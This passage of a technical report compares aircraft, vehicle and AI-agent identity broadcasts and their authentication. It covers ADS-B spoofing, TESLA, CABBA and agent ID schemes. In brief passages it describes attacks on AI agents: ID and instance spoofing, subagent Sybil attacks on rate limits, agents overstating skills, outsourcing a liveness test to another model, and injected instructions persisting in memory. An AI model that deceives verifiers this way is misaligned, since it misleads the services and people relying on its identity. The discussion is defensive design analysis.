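| Location | Position, and whether it is on the pavement or the road | Postcode area; full address at checkout |
| Current state | Velocity, and size rounded up | Goods and price in this order |
| Plan | Path for the next ten seconds | None |
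| Time of sending | Yes | Yes |
| Proof | The sender is an authorised robot | At checkout, the agent may spend this amount |
| Kept in records | Owner, customer, full route | Person who gave the instruction, budget |

### A name, or only a presence

The approaching car needs an identifier for the robot only to link successive messages into one track and to tell two robots apart, so it does not need the owner's name. A pedestrian whom the robot knocks over does need to know who owns it, but is close enough to read a number painted on its side. Nobody can read the number on a drone 100 metres up, which is the best argument for including that number in the drone's radio message.

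The random number lets the shop keep the chairs and the printer paper in one basket. Until checkout, the shop can show prices without knowing the buyer's name. It may still want to know that a recognised service runs the agent, but that is an attribute and does not require a name.

### Current state, or the path ahead

The BSM's path prediction is a circle. One way to find its radius is to divide speed by yaw rate, so a car travelling at 15 metres per second and turning at 0.1 radians per second is on a curve of radius 150 metres. A receiver that already has both numbers can do this calculation, so the extra field is most useful when the sender has better information, such as a map or a camera view of the bend. The Federal Register allows senders to use either the calculation or this kind of information. It also warns that predictions may be badly wrong during lane changes, when neighbouring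 drivers would most want them. The altitude selected on an aircraft's autopilot is more informative because receivers can't calculate it from the aircraft's present motion.

A robot has a planned route, so it can report real intentions too. The car needs notice that the robot will step off the kerb in four seconds, but it doesn't need the rest of the route, which ends at a customer's front door.

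The purchasing agent should be more guarded, because a buyer and a seller want different prices, whereas two drivers both want to avoid a crash. If the shop learns that the agent may pay up to £90 for a chair, it has little reason to offer one at £70. The agent or its user can send the limit directly to the payment provider, which needs it to refuse a larger charge.

### Exact or coarse

NHTSA's treatment of vehicle size is a good model. One option in its proposal was to report length in steps of 0.2 metres, so that vehicles of 10.01 and 10.12 metres would both appear as 10.2. Fewer vehicles would be identifiable by their length, and because the figure is rounded up, any error would make the receiver slightly more cautious.

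Position is harder to keep private, because blurring it to protect the driver would hide which lane the car is in. CDT (2017), a US digital rights group, told NHTSA that messages accurate to 1.5 metres could be linked to each other and to the driver using cheap, readily available means.

For the robot, 1.5 metres is too coarse. The pavement runs beside the traffic lane, so an error of that size could make a robot waiting at the kerb appear to be in the road. Cars would brake unnecessarily, and their drivers would soon learn to ignore the warning. NHTSA's figure was also a one-sigma limit, which roughly a third of readings would exceed if the errors follow a normal distribution. Better satellite positioning would help, but it would be simpler to add the field for pavement or road, which the robot can set from its own cameras.

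### All the time, or only near others

How often a machine has to send depends on how quickly its last message goes out of date. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second is half a metre from its last reported position after a third of a second. If the message includes velocity, the receiver can project the position forward, and the error comes only from changes in velocity. With an acceleration a, that error is ½at² after t seconds, so at 1 metre per second squared it takes a second to reach half a metre. Including velocity therefore lets the robot send a third as often for the same error. It should still send two or three times a second, so that one lost message doesn't push the error past half a metre.

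The robot does not need to transmit all day. Most pedestrians carry no receiver for these messages, and a low speed and a light protect them better. The robot could start transmitting fifteen metres before a crossing, about ten seconds away at its usual pace, and continue whenever it is on the road. Waiting until it receives a message from a car would save more radio time, but if the car did the same, neither would ever transmit. If machines are to transmit only when others are near, one device has to transmit first, perhaps one installed at the crossing.

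Remote ID has no such condition. eCFR's *Operation of standard remote identification unmanned aircraft* requires the broadcast from take-off to shutdown, even over an empty field, which suits a scheme meant for tracing. The purchasing agent can instead send its fields only with each request. Regular messages between purchases would show the shop when the firm is working without helping the shop decide anything.

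### Leaving room for later versions

People will eventually want to change the message's fields. ADS-B has had three versions, numbered 0 to 2, and the first did not include a version number. Later versions send the number in a status message, so a receiver can identify a version 0 aircraft only by waiting and not receiving that message. ETSI designed the second release of the CAM so that first-release receivers can still decode it and use the parts they know. A scheme for agents will probably need both a version number from the start and new versions that older receivers can decode, since the services that check its messages will not all update on the same day.

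## Authenticating radio broadcasts from aircraft and cars

A receiver in a cockpit or a car has seconds to check whether a message came from the aircraft or car it names. Engineers designed vehicle messaging with a signature on every message before the first equipped cars went on sale. Aircraft have sent unsigned ADS-B messages for about two decades, and researchers are now trying to add authentication to a format with no spare bits.

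### How anyone can invent an aircraft

An ADS-B receiver accepts any message that has the right layout and a matching checksum. Since anyone can calculate the checksum, a transmitter on the ground can report a nonexistent aircraft or a false position for a real one. It can also replay old messages.

Andrei Costin and Aurélien Francillon demonstrated this at the Black Hat security conference in 2012. Later reviews, such as one by Manesh and Kaabouch in 2017, covered the same weaknesses. *CABBA*, a 2023 preprint by Ngamboé, Niu and colleagues, proposes a remedy and warns that false messages could cause delays, conflicts between aircraft and unnecessary manoeuvres.

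### Why a signature does not fit

A common digital signature is 512 bits long. An ADS-B message has 56 bits of content, so the signature alone would take up ten messages. If each message keeps its five-bit type code, only 51 bits are free and the signature needs eleven messages.

Signing every message this way would multiply an aircraft's traffic by twelve, so about 125 aircraft would fill the channel, rather than the 1,500 or so in the earlier rough estimate. An aircraft could instead sign in batches. At 6.2 messages a second it sends 31 in five seconds, and one signature for all of them would add eleven more, or 35%. But the check fails if any of the 42 messages is missing. If one message in ten is lost, the chance of receiving all 42 is 0.9⁴², or 1.2%.

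A message authentication code is a checksum that depends on a secret key as well as on the message. It is much shorter than a digital signature, and 28 bits can be enough. But a receiver needs the key to check the code, and anyone with the key can also produce valid codes. Giving the key to every receiver in the world would therefore also give it to forgers.

### TESLA, or releasing the key late

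TESLA, a protocol that Adrian Perrig, Ran Canetti and colleagues published in 2002, solves this by using each key for a short time and then making it public. It needs a one-way function F, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Moskowitz, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *ADS-B Authentication*, a proposal for aircraft, apply it as follows:

1. Before the flight, the transponder divides the flight time into N intervals of five seconds and picks a random key K_N for the last one. It then calculates K_(N−1) = F(K_N), K_(N−2) = F(K_(N−1)) and so on, down to K_0.
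2. It signs K_0 with an ordinary digital signature and publishes it with the start time.
3. During interval i, it attaches to each message a 28-bit code that it calculates from the message and a key derived from K_i.
4. About half a second after the interval ends, it broadcasts K_i.
5. The receiver checks that F(K_i) equals K_(i−1), which it already trusts. It then recalculates the code on each message it stored during the interval and compares.

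The transponder uses the keys in the reverse of the order it made them. On a flight with three intervals, it makes K_3, K_2, K_1 and K_0, then uses K_1 first. Somebody who hears K_1 can work out K_0, which is no use, but cannot work out K_2. A receiver that misses K_1 can recover it from K_2 five seconds later, so missing a key delays verification but loses no messages. One signature can support the whole flight. A receiver that has only K_0 near the end of a 14-hour flight must apply F about 10,000 times, which is quick on a modern processor.

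A longer code is harder to guess. An earlier aviation design called SAT used 16 bits. At 120 microseconds a message, a forger could transmit all 65,536 possible codes in eight seconds. With 28 bits, the same attack takes about nine hours of continuous transmission and would block the channel for everybody.

### What delay and clocks TESLA needs

The key for a message sent at the start of an interval arrives about 5.5 seconds later, and the average wait is three seconds. A cockpit display can show the aircraft immediately and mark it as unconfirmed, but a fake aircraft could then also appear for a few seconds.

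The scheme is secure only if the receiver can tell that a message arrived before its key became public. Otherwise, a forger could pick up the key, write a message with a slightly earlier time and send it. Moskowitz and colleagues recommend a release delay of 0.5 to 0.7 seconds but give no figure for clock accuracy. One follows from the delay. Suppose the receiver's clock may be wrong by up to ε in either direction and a genuine message takes up to τ to arrive. To keep every genuine message, the receiver must accept messages until its own clock shows τ + ε after the interval. To exclude every forgery, it must stop before its clock could show d − ε, where d is the release delay. Both are possible only if

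d > τ + 2ε

If d = 0.5 seconds and the signal is direct, arriving in about a millisecond, the clock must be accurate to within a quarter of a second. If a ground station takes 0.3 seconds to rebroadcast the message, the limit is a tenth of a second. Time from satellite navigation is normally much more accurate than this. But an attacker who fakes the satellite signals and sets a receiver's clock back by more than half a second could make it accept forged messages.

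### CABBA's use of the existing signal

Even with short codes, SAT would have increased an aircraft's traffic by 35%. CABBA avoids most of that increase by carrying data in the signal's phase, which current receivers ignore. ADS-B sends its 112 bits as a series of radio pulses, and a receiver reads them from the pulses' timing. Phase is the point in its cycle at which the wave inside a pulse starts. If the transmitter chooses among eight phases, each pulse carries three more bits, which adds 336 bits to the message. Reference and error-correction bits use 132 of these, leaving 204 for other data. RTCA, the US body that writes avionics standards, included this "phase overlay" as an option in its 2020 ADS-B standard.

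Ngamboé and colleagues put the code for each message in the overlay and send the keys in separate packets. Some of these packets also contain the aircraft's signature on the key, and others contain the aircraft's public key signed by an authority, which serves as a certificate. A receiver that has no certificate yet can still separate two transmitters using the same address, because their keys belong to different chains, but it can't determine which is the real aircraft.

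The team, which included engineers from Collins Aerospace and Bombardier, tested whether existing equipment would still work. They generated messages for an imaginary aircraft and transmitted them to a portable receiver that private pilots use and to a certified Collins unit for business jets and airliners. Both displayed the aircraft correctly. The team sent only ordinary messages with codes in the overlay. They left out the key and certificate packets, reasoning that old receivers would ignore them. That is plausible but untested, and some of these packets are about twice as long as any ADS-B message. The team calls for tests on more equipment, followed by flight tests.

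One estimate of the extra traffic from CABBA used a day's recordings from a receiver near Paris Orly airport in August 2023 and assumed that every aircraft used the protocol. Ordinary ADS-B messages occupied between 2.4% and 9.8% of the channel, depending on the hour. When each aircraft sent a signed key and a certificate every five seconds, the number of packets rose by 3.8% on average and never by more than 5.8%. Sending signed keys every 15 seconds and certificates every 30 reduced the average increase to 1.6%.

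These percentages count packets, but the new packets are longer. For an aircraft sending 31 messages in five seconds, the paper's packet lengths imply about 13% more airtime at the frequent setting and 5% at the infrequent one. Airtime is the fairer measure to compare with SAT's 35%, and CABBA's overhead is still much lower.

The preprint puts the average wait for a key at about three seconds near an airport, where radar typically updates every ten. At 100 to 150 nautical miles, where it estimates that 83% of packets are lost, it puts the wait at 14 seconds. Its formula allows for at most two lost keys in a row, though, and at that loss rate there would often be more. Without that limit, the average wait is T/2 + Tp/(1 − p), where T is the number of seconds between keys and p is the loss rate, which gives about 27 seconds at that range. Controllers could still use the messages in the meantime,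 but the messages would be unconfirmed for nearly three radar updates.

The overlay also needs a fairly strong signal. In simulations with random noise, the eight-phase version met the standard's error limit only above a certain signal strength, and a sixteen-phase version did not meet it. A distant receiver may therefore be able to read a message but not its code. Ngamboé, Niu and colleagues (2025) published the peer-reviewed version in the *International Journal of Critical Infrastructure Protection*.

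### The 2026 internet drafts

Moskowitz and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote CABBA, are turning the idea into a detailed specification. It is an internet draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF, the internet's main standards body. It isn't a standard, and the August 2026 version expires in February 2027.

The first version, dated 30 March, also aimed to relieve the crowded channel. Moskowitz and colleagues packed two ordinary messages into the overlay, so that an aircraft could eventually send half as many transmissions, or a third as many if the pulses carried another message. But losing one transmission could then mean losing three messages. At first, the code would have protected only the overlay, not the message in the pulses.

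In the 30 July version, Moskowitz and colleagues changed both. The code now covers the pulses and the overlay, and the overlay repeats the previous one or two messages, so a receiver that misses a position report can recover it from the next transmission. They also shortened the timestamp from 32 bits to 24. The 21 August version settles more of the cryptography, including the functions that every device must support.

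Unlike CABBA, the August version keeps every transmission at the standard length. A signed key takes 814 bits, which the transponder spreads over the overlays of five transmissions while the pulses still carry ordinary messages. Authentication therefore takes no extra airtime, but the receiver needs all five parts. If it loses one transmission in ten, it gets a complete set 59% of the time. A sixth transmission that lets it rebuild any one missing part would raise this to 89%. Moskowitz and colleagues recommend error correction of this kind but have not chosen a method.

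Three larger problems remain open:

- **Quantum computers.** A large enough quantum computer could forge the signatures in the draft, and the approved replacements are too long for the channel. One of the smaller candidates under consideration would lengthen the compact certificate from 1,012 bits to about 19,400. Sending that would take about a hundred transmissions, or 16 seconds of everything the aircraft sends. Ground stations could download it instead, but the draft has no solution for one aircraft checking another over an ocean.
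- **Old transponders.** Moskowitz and colleagues think that most modern avionics could get the overlay through a software update. Many units in small private aircraft probably have the signal processing fixed in hardware and would need replacing. Few transponders of any age have tamper-resistant storage for a private key.
- **Certificates.** Each country would issue certificates to its own aircraft, and other countries' receivers would have to trust them. The draft leaves most of the details to a separate document.

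At a joint meeting of the US and European standards committees in February 2026, a speaker presented a rival proposal, a European research project's method of authenticating overlay messages. The minutes record no decision on it (RTCA, 2026). Moskowitz (2026) wrote on an IETF mailing list that the draft needed revising to match a presentation to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, and described work with the FAA on standard aircraft certificates. ICAO already uses TESLA in its design for authenticating satellite navigation corrections, according to *TESLA Update* (Moskowitz and Canetti, 2025).

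### Cars sign every message

IEEE 1609.2, the standard for secure vehicle messages, uses ordinary digital signatures. The car signs the message together with the time and a code for the type of application, so a receiver can reject a message that is old or that the car's certificate does not permit. The signature is 64 bytes, more than four times the length of an entire ADS-B message. Cars can send signatures this long because their channel is faster and far fewer senders share it, since each car's signal reaches a few hundred metres.

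TESLA would save space but work poorly for cars, because a receiver must wait for a key before it can authenticate a message. An aircraft's message may wait 5.5 seconds for its key, and a car at 50 km/h travels 76 metres in that time. Shorter intervals would reduce the wait, but a driver about to hit a braking car needs the warning at once. With a signature, the receiver can check the message as soon as it arrives.

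The certificate is longer than the signature, so cars do not send it with every message. A US car attaches the full certificate about twice a second. Its other messages carry an eight-byte hash that lets receivers recognise a certificate they have already stored. European cars normally attach the certificate once a second, and also when they hear from a car they do not know. If the certificate is 125 bytes and one message in five includes it, the security data averages 95 bytes a message instead of 189. However, a car meeting a new neighbour may wait up to half a second, or a full second in Europe, before it can check that car's messages. These pseudonym certificates prove that the sender is authorised without naming the car.

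The receiver has more work to do than the sender. A car in range of 100 others that each send ten messages a second receives 1,000 a second. If it checked them one at a time, it would have a millisecond for each, or a third of a millisecond in a traffic jam with 300 cars in range. European cars send less often at low speed, so 100 of them travelling at 50 km/h would produce about 330 messages a second.

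Carmakers can install a chip designed for checking signatures, or they can have the car check fewer of them. The car can first use the unverified positions to calculate which vehicles are on a collision course, then check a signature only when it is about to warn the driver. This works because most messages come from cars that pose no threat. But an attacker can send many forged messages that look threatening, and the car has to check each one. It therefore still needs enough capacity to handle a surge of alarming messages, or a rule for which to check first.

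### Signing from the start or adding it later

The aircraft proposals show how much harder it is to add authentication to a system already in use. They had to fit the authentication data where old receivers would not notice it. An earlier European project funded by Engage measured how many errors different overlay configurations produced in a realistic radio environment, then modified TESLA based on the results. Ngamboé and colleagues expect that agreeing a standard and making it mandatory would take at least five to ten years.

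Even then, a forger could leave out the code and pose as an aircraft with an old transponder. Receivers could keep a list of aircraft that always send codes, which would stop anyone impersonating those aircraft but not anyone inventing one that isn't on the list. Protection against invented aircraft starts only when a region treats every unauthenticated aircraft as suspect, and a regulator can't do that while many real aircraft are unequipped.

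A good argument against authentication is that ADS-B became nearly universal because it was so simple. A manufacturer can build a receiver without getting keys from anyone, and private pilots, airports and networks of volunteers all use the same signal. No government had to decide which foreign certificates to trust before aircraft could start transmitting. But signed car messages are still rare on most roads.

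Much of this argument applies to encryption but not to signatures. Anyone can read a signed message and ignore the signature, as the two old receivers did with CABBA's codes. Car radios have also spread slowly for other reasons, chiefly that neither driver gets a warning until both cars are equipped and that US regulators changed the radio standard. By contrast, the law required aircraft operators in busy airspace to install ADS-B Out.

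The difficulty of setting up certificates is a stronger argument for having required ADS-B without authentication. ICAO runs a directory through which countries share the keys for checking electronic passports, and Ngamboé and colleagues suggest extending it to aircraft. They count 90 participating countries, fewer than half of ICAO's members. If regulators had waited for a worldwide system of aircraft certificates before requiring ADS-B, pilots and controllers would probably have gone without its traffic information for years. Adding authentication codes to the original message format would also have used about a third more of a channel that is now crowded.

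A new system can avoid most of this conflict if its first version leaves room for a signature that receivers without keys can ignore. Senders can then begin signing before all authorities have agreed to trust one another. The rules should also set a date after which receivers stop treating unsigned messages the same as signed ones, because until then a forger can pose as an old device.

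## Giving software agents verifiable identifiers

A web request has plenty of room for a signature, and a website can usually fetch the sender's key in well under a second, so the limits that made authentication hard for aircraft mostly don't apply to software agents. Deciding what an agent's identifier should refer to is harder. An aircraft is one object for its whole life, but an AI agent can run as a thousand copies at once, and its user can duplicate it, merge it with another agent or restart it from last week's conversation.

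### What an ID contains and who sees it

Chan and colleagues define an ID as a container for an identifier and its attributes. They suggest a two-part identifier, with one part shared by every copy of a system and the other unique to the instance. A travel company's agent might present "tripmate-3:8f41c2", where "tripmate-3" is the product and version and "8f41c2" is one customer's running copy.

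The deployer would link an instance's ID to the system card, a database of incidents involving the system, and any instances that created it or that it created. A ten-minute chat has no history of its own, so the system's incidents are the best guide to how it might behave. An agent that runs for months could build up its own history, and the ID could link to that as well.

Services, users and other agents would receive the ID when they deal with the agent, while auditors and regulators would get it later from records. These groups need not see the same attributes. A system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) may contain private details, but it may also contain a jailbreak, text meant to make the model ignore its rules. The other party would want to know about a jailbreak, so the deployer could check the prompt and disclose only the result. Withholding a customer's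 name is safer than trusting the recipient not to pass it on.

Companies in the middle have to forward the ID. A bank that carries out an agent's payment should show the ID to the payee, and a firm that builds its product on another company's system should link to that company's ID.

### Three ways to fake an ID

Chan and colleagues describe three attacks that could make an agent's ID worthless to a shop, even if the ID names a reputable deployer and links to a clean incident record.

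Somebody could tamper with a genuine ID on its way to the shop, perhaps by replacing the link. TLS, the encryption on ordinary web connections, prevents this, but it protects only one connection at a time. If a bank forwards the ID to a payee, the payee has to trust the bank not to have changed it, unless the deployer also signed the ID.

In ID spoofing, the attacker writes an ID from scratch and claims that the deployer wrote it. The deployer can counter this by signing every ID, if necessary with a trusted third party confirming who owns the key.

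Instance spoofing, in which an attacker attaches a copy of a real, signed ID to a different agent, is harder to prevent. The signature is still valid, so the shop has to check that the ID belongs to the agent it is dealing with. Chan and colleagues point to C2PA, a standard for recording the origin of photos and other media, which binds a signed statement to one piece of content. A deployer could similarly sign the ID together with each request the agent sends. ChatGPT's signed requests come close to this, but they carry no instance number. If OpenAI added one, a site could be sure that OpenAI had written it, but would still depend on OpenAI to give each session the right number.

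A signature cannot show that an owner has deliberately lent an ID to someone else. An attacker who got past the checks could also send spam under an innocent person's ID, and that person may lack the expertise to show where the system failed. Chan and colleagues therefore advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

### Model, product, instance or session

The same agent can have several names at once, and each is useful for something different.

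| What the identifier refers to | When it changes | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model: one set of trained weights | The developer retrains it | Look up published tests |
| Product: a model with its software and standing instructions | The deployer updates any of these | Find the deployer and the known faults |
| Workload: one process on one server | The process restarts | Trace a fault to a machine |
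| Instance: one user's running copy and its history | The user starts a new one | Stop or investigate one copy |
| Session: one login or connection | The connection ends | Keep a shopping basket together |
| Subagent: an instance that another instance created | Its part of the task ends | Find out where the task came from |

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) warn in *AI Identity*, a review of about 80 sources, that confusing these levels leads to mismatched solutions. A model card, for example, describes a model but offers no cryptographic guarantee that a company is running that model.

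The right level for an identifier depends on what the party reading it wants to do. If one copy of an agent spams a forum and the forum blocks the whole product, every other customer's agent loses access. If the forum blocks only the session, the agent can reconnect a minute later. Blocking the instance avoids both problems until the user starts a new chat. To stop the user as well, the forum needs help from the deployer, which can link instances to an account.

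Subagents can also be used to get around rate limits. If a shop allows each instance ten requests a minute, an agent with nine subagents gets a hundred. This is a form of Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many, and the shop can prevent it only by counting an agent and its subagents together. A deployer can easily record which of its own instances created which. But if an agent starts a subagent with a different deployer, the second deployer sees only a customer account. The parent agent could sign a statement containing the subagent's public key, which the subagent would show to the shop, but Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying chains of such statements.

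In *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends a short-lived identity bound to a signature of the agent's current code and model. Other systems would check this identity at every critical operation, and an agent with altered code would fail the check. But a deployer releasing three updates a week creates three identities, and the agent's incident record has to carry over from one to the next. An agent that has picked up malicious instructions from a web page would also pass the check, since its code and model are unchanged.

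### Reloaded, forked, copied and merged agents

Suppose a user closes an agent on Friday and reopens the saved conversation on Monday. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest that the agent keep its ID, because the earlier conversation still affects its behavior. If the deployer issues a new ID instead, it should link the new ID to the old one. The user can evade either rule by pasting the old conversation into a new chat. The deployer could look for this by comparing the user's inputs across chats, but Chan and colleagues consider this invasive and think it may be appropriate only when the stakes are high.

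A fork happens when the user asks for a second answer to the same question and then continues both conversations. The two share a history but no longer affect each other, so each gets its own ID with a link to their common ancestor. A user can avoid the link by opening a second chat and retyping the same inputs.

Copying is like forking, except that the copy belongs to someone else, such as a colleague who takes over a shared conversation. Chan and colleagues treat the copy as a new instance. A link to the original would let people who deal with the copy see whether the original had caused trouble, but it might also reveal something about the first user. The colleague can avoid a link by receiving the text in an email and pasting it in.

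In a merge, software combines two agents into a third. One example in the proposal is a program that has two users' agents debate and gives both users the result. The original agents can keep running separately, so the merged agent gets a new ID with links to both. If a user runs the merging software on their own computer, each deployer sees ordinary requests to its own agent and neither can detect the merge.

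Fine-tuning, or additional training, can change the behaviour of every instance that uses the resulting model. The product part of the identifier should therefore change, with a link to the original product. A deployer that fine-tunes a model for its customers will know that a new identifier is needed, but users can fine-tune a downloadable model themselves, with nobody else involved to assign one.

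Most of these links are easy to avoid, so a missing link is very weak evidence that an agent has no history. Existing links are still useful, particularly for tracing faults in the agents of people who had no reason to hide anything.

Long-term memory complicates the rules. Chan and colleagues' basic definition of an instance leaves memory out, but some products let one chat draw on notes from another. A malicious instruction in those notes can reach every chat that reads them. To handle this, a deployer could give the store of notes its own identifier and link each chat to it.

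### What existing credentials prove

Most organisations are not yet choosing between these levels. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9% treat agents as having separate identities. Another 45.6% run agents on shared API keys, which are long passwords for software, and the rest let agents use credentials that belong to people. In *Back to the Future* (2026), a post from the US standards agency NIST, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo point out that an API key does not prove identity, because anyone who has it can use it.

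Better credentials already exist, and each proves something different.

A workload certificate identifies a running program. In SPIFFE, the most mature standard for this, a program requests a certificate when it starts. An identity service checks properties of the program, such as which account it runs under, and issues a short-lived certificate if they match what the operator registered. WIMSE, an IETF working group, is extending the idea to programs that call each other across systems. A workload certificate is good evidence that a request came from the operator's servers. But one process may handle hundreds of customers' chats, and all of them would share its certificate. The certificate also cannot show what the program will do next.

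A delegated access token shows that somebody gave permission. The usual standard is OAuth, which apps use to request access to, for example, a user's calendar. The user logs in to the calendar service and approves a list of permissions, and the service gives the agent a token to present with each request. The agent never learns the password. The token can also name the agent separately from the user, so that the service's records show who acted and for whom. If the user hands over the password instead, the service cannot tell the agent from the user.

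A plain OAuth token has the same weakness as an API key, since a thief can use it until it expires. An extension called DPoP ties the token to a private key that the agent must use to sign each request, so a stolen token is useless on its own.

OAuth works well for one step of delegation. Suppose a travel agent is allowed to read a user's calendar and spend £500, and it starts a subagent to book a hotel. The subagent should get permission to spend perhaps £200 and no access to the calendar, and any agent the subagent starts should get still less. The hotel would have to verify every step back to the user, and plain OAuth does not support this. Fisher and Galluzzo mention work on Transaction Tokens, which would carry the permissions along the chain and narrow them at each step.

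Signed web requests, like those from ChatGPT's browser, prove only that the sender holds the private key matching a published public key. But they suit agents that visit sites with no prior arrangement, while SPIFFE and OAuth work best between systems whose operators have already set up a connection.

Agents can also publish signed descriptions of themselves. In A2A, a protocol that Google introduced for communication between agents, this description is a file called an "Agent Card", which lists an agent's skills and how to contact it. The publisher of a signed card can still exaggerate the agent's skills. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by the security firm Trustwave, which found that a malicious agent could win most of the available tasks by overstating its abilities, without faking its identity.

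The last route needs no central provider. A decentralised identifier, or DID, is a string that the agent's owner creates. It points to a public record, often on a blockchain, that contains the agent's public keys. Anyone can check that an agent holds the matching private key, even if they have never heard of its owner. A DID alone proves only that this is the same key holder as before. To prove anything else, the agent needs signed credentials from somebody the other party trusts.

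### AgentDID's challenge and response

Xu and colleagues built and tested a system of this kind, in which two agents that have never met can check each other. It works as follows:

1. The agent's owner registers a DID on the Ethereum blockchain with two public keys. The agent uses one to sign its messages, and the owner keeps the other to change the record. A thief who breaks into the agent cannot take over its identity permanently.
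2. Issuers check the agent's claims and sign credentials. To confirm which model the agent uses, an issuer sends it a fresh prompt and looks for a watermark, a hidden pattern that some developers build into their models' text.
3. When a second agent wants to deal with the first, it sends a random challenge. The first agent signs the challenge along with its credentials. The second looks up the public key on the blockchain, checks the signatures and expiry dates, and confirms that it trusts the issuers.
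4. The second agent sets a small task, such as summarising a new piece of text, finding today's date and computing a hash of the text, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. A correct and prompt answer shows that the model and its tools are working.
5. If the two have already been talking, each computes a hash of the conversation so far. Matching hashes show that neither side has lost part of it.

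In the experiments, registration took 15.4 seconds and would have cost about $0.88 at average Ethereum prices for the year to November 2025. Checking the identity took about 6.5 seconds, mostly spent waiting for the blockchain. The small task took about as long, mostly spent waiting for the language model, and the comparison of conversations took less than a second. The whole exchange took about 13.5 seconds, whether one pair of agents or fifty pairs were running it.

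Throughput rose from 0.07 completed exchanges a second with one pair to 3.25 with fifty. If each exchange takes 13.5 seconds, fifty pairs should complete 3.7 a second, so the measured rate is 12% below the expected one. This shows that fifty pairs barely slow each other down, but it is weak evidence about the millions of agents that Xu and colleagues have in mind, because the test never reached the system's limit.

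The price is reasonable for an agent that lasts for months. If every chat counted as an instance, as Chan and colleagues propose, registering a million chats would cost $880,000. A deployer could instead register once and sign an identifier for each chat with its own key, but the other party would then depend on the deployer again.

Xu and colleagues prove that forging an identity is infeasible if the underlying cryptography is secure and the owners and issuers are honest. Their checks on an agent's current state are less convincing. An agent could forward the small task it is given to a more capable agent and return the answer as its own. The proof doesn't exclude this, because it defines readiness by what the other party can observe. Matching hashes show that both sides have the same transcript, but the transcript leaves out the other side's private instructions. The watermark check happens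 when the issuer signs the credential, so the agent could switch models afterwards. The measurements also don't include this check, because the prototype's issuer only fills in a stored template and signs it.

### Standards in late 2026

NIST began its work on the subject in February with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). It proposed a project to demonstrate how organisations could apply existing identity standards to agents. It also asked for views on some of the questions above, including whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for a single task, and whether it should belong to particular hardware, to software or to an organisation. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the summary of a November talk by Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

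NIST has since started a series of posts. In August, Fisher and Galluzzo wrote that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of whoever operates them, and that existing standards are the right foundation. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) followed on 27 October. NIST plans further posts, an online resource hub and formal publications, so companies building agents have its advice but so far no finished guidance.

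Otsuka and colleagues disagree with NIST about what to build on. They argue that identity systems for people cannot be adapted to agents and that designers must start from first principles. An agent has no body to anchor its identity, copies of it can run at the same time, and the same input can produce different behaviour. But they rate SPIFFE and WIMSE as ready for production and OAuth as partly adequate, which supports much of NIST's position. The evidence for starting again is strongest for long chains of delegation, especially between organisations, and much weaker for a company that only needs to identify its own agents.

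An IETF draft called AIMS tries to combine the existing pieces and includes rules for managing an agent from creation to retirement. When Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it in April, it was an individual submission to the WIMSE group, and its security sections were still unwritten. MCP, the widely used protocol that connects agents to tools, leaves identity out by design, though it has added support for OAuth. Commercial products have moved faster than the standards, but they issue credentials in incompatible formats and rely on different authorities, so a company that buys one today may have to replace it.

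### Agents that people run themselves

Schemes that depend on a deployer fail when an agent has none. Xu and colleagues note that open models and free software let individuals build and run agents on their own computers. The owner of such an agent can change its code, its instructions and anything it reports about itself.

Many of these agents use their owner's accounts. If a developer's coding agent deletes a database while logged in as the developer, the company's records show that the developer did it. Fisher and Galluzzo suggest running local agents in a restricted environment, such as a sealed container, to limit the damage. Giving the agent its own account would make the records accurate, and a company can do that without a new standard. A shop or a bank has a harder problem, because it doesn't control a customer's agent and may not be able to tell the agent from the customer. The FIDO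 Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is looking at agent credentials bound to a user's identity, but this work is at an early stage.

Chan and colleagues suggest taking inspiration from Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates to websites. A website's software requests a certificate for its domain name, and Let's Encrypt replies with a random token. The software puts the token at an agreed address on the site, and Let's Encrypt fetches it and issues the certificate within seconds. A similar service could work with the software that people use to run agents, so that each agent would request its ID automatically. Chan and colleagues leave the practical details to later work.

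One of those details is what the service would test. A website's certificate shows visitors that they have reached a domain name they already know, but an agent on a home computer usually has no name that means anything to a shop. The service could check that the agent holds a particular private key, and a shop could use the resulting ID to recognise a returning agent. However, anyone can generate as many keys as they like, so a user whose agent the shop had blocked could get a new ID immediately.

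The service could make IDs harder to replace by asking for something scarce, such as a phone number or a bank account. This would give the service information about the user, and some people run their own agents to avoid sharing that information. The service could instead ask only for a working email address. If the agent malfunctioned, a forum could complain to the service, which would forward the complaint without revealing the address. That would help with careless owners, but a scammer would ignore the complaint.

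The choice of test matters because people may in practice need an ID. Chan and colleagues warn that users may come to prefer agents that deal only with other agents that present IDs. Anyone without an ID would then have to use a large deployer or lose access. Services can reduce this pressure by asking for an ID only when they need one. For a purchase, a shop mainly needs the user's bank to confirm that the agent may spend the money, and the bank can do that no matter who runs the software.

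## Detecting authentic messages that are false

A message with a valid signature can still be wrong, because an authorised sender may have bad information or be lying. To detect this, a receiver has to compare the message with other evidence, such as the sender's earlier messages, a radar echo or other receivers' measurements. Much more of this evidence exists for aircraft and cars than for AI agents.

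### Aircraft that broadcast a wrong position in good faith

Signals from navigation satellites are very weak by the time they reach a receiver, and the civil GPS signal carries no authentication. A transmitter on the ground can therefore drown them out (jamming) or imitate them (satellite navigation spoofing). Jamming leaves the receiver without a position, while spoofing makes it calculate a wrong one from signals that look normal.

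According to *Navigating Turbulence* (Felux, Lenders and colleagues, 2025), most airliners detect a false GPS position and stop navigating by GPS. But most aircraft take the position in their ADS-B messages from GPS alone, so the crew may be on course while the aircraft broadcasts a position in another country. The authentication codes proposed for ADS-B would not help, because the aircraft would attach a valid code to the wrong position.

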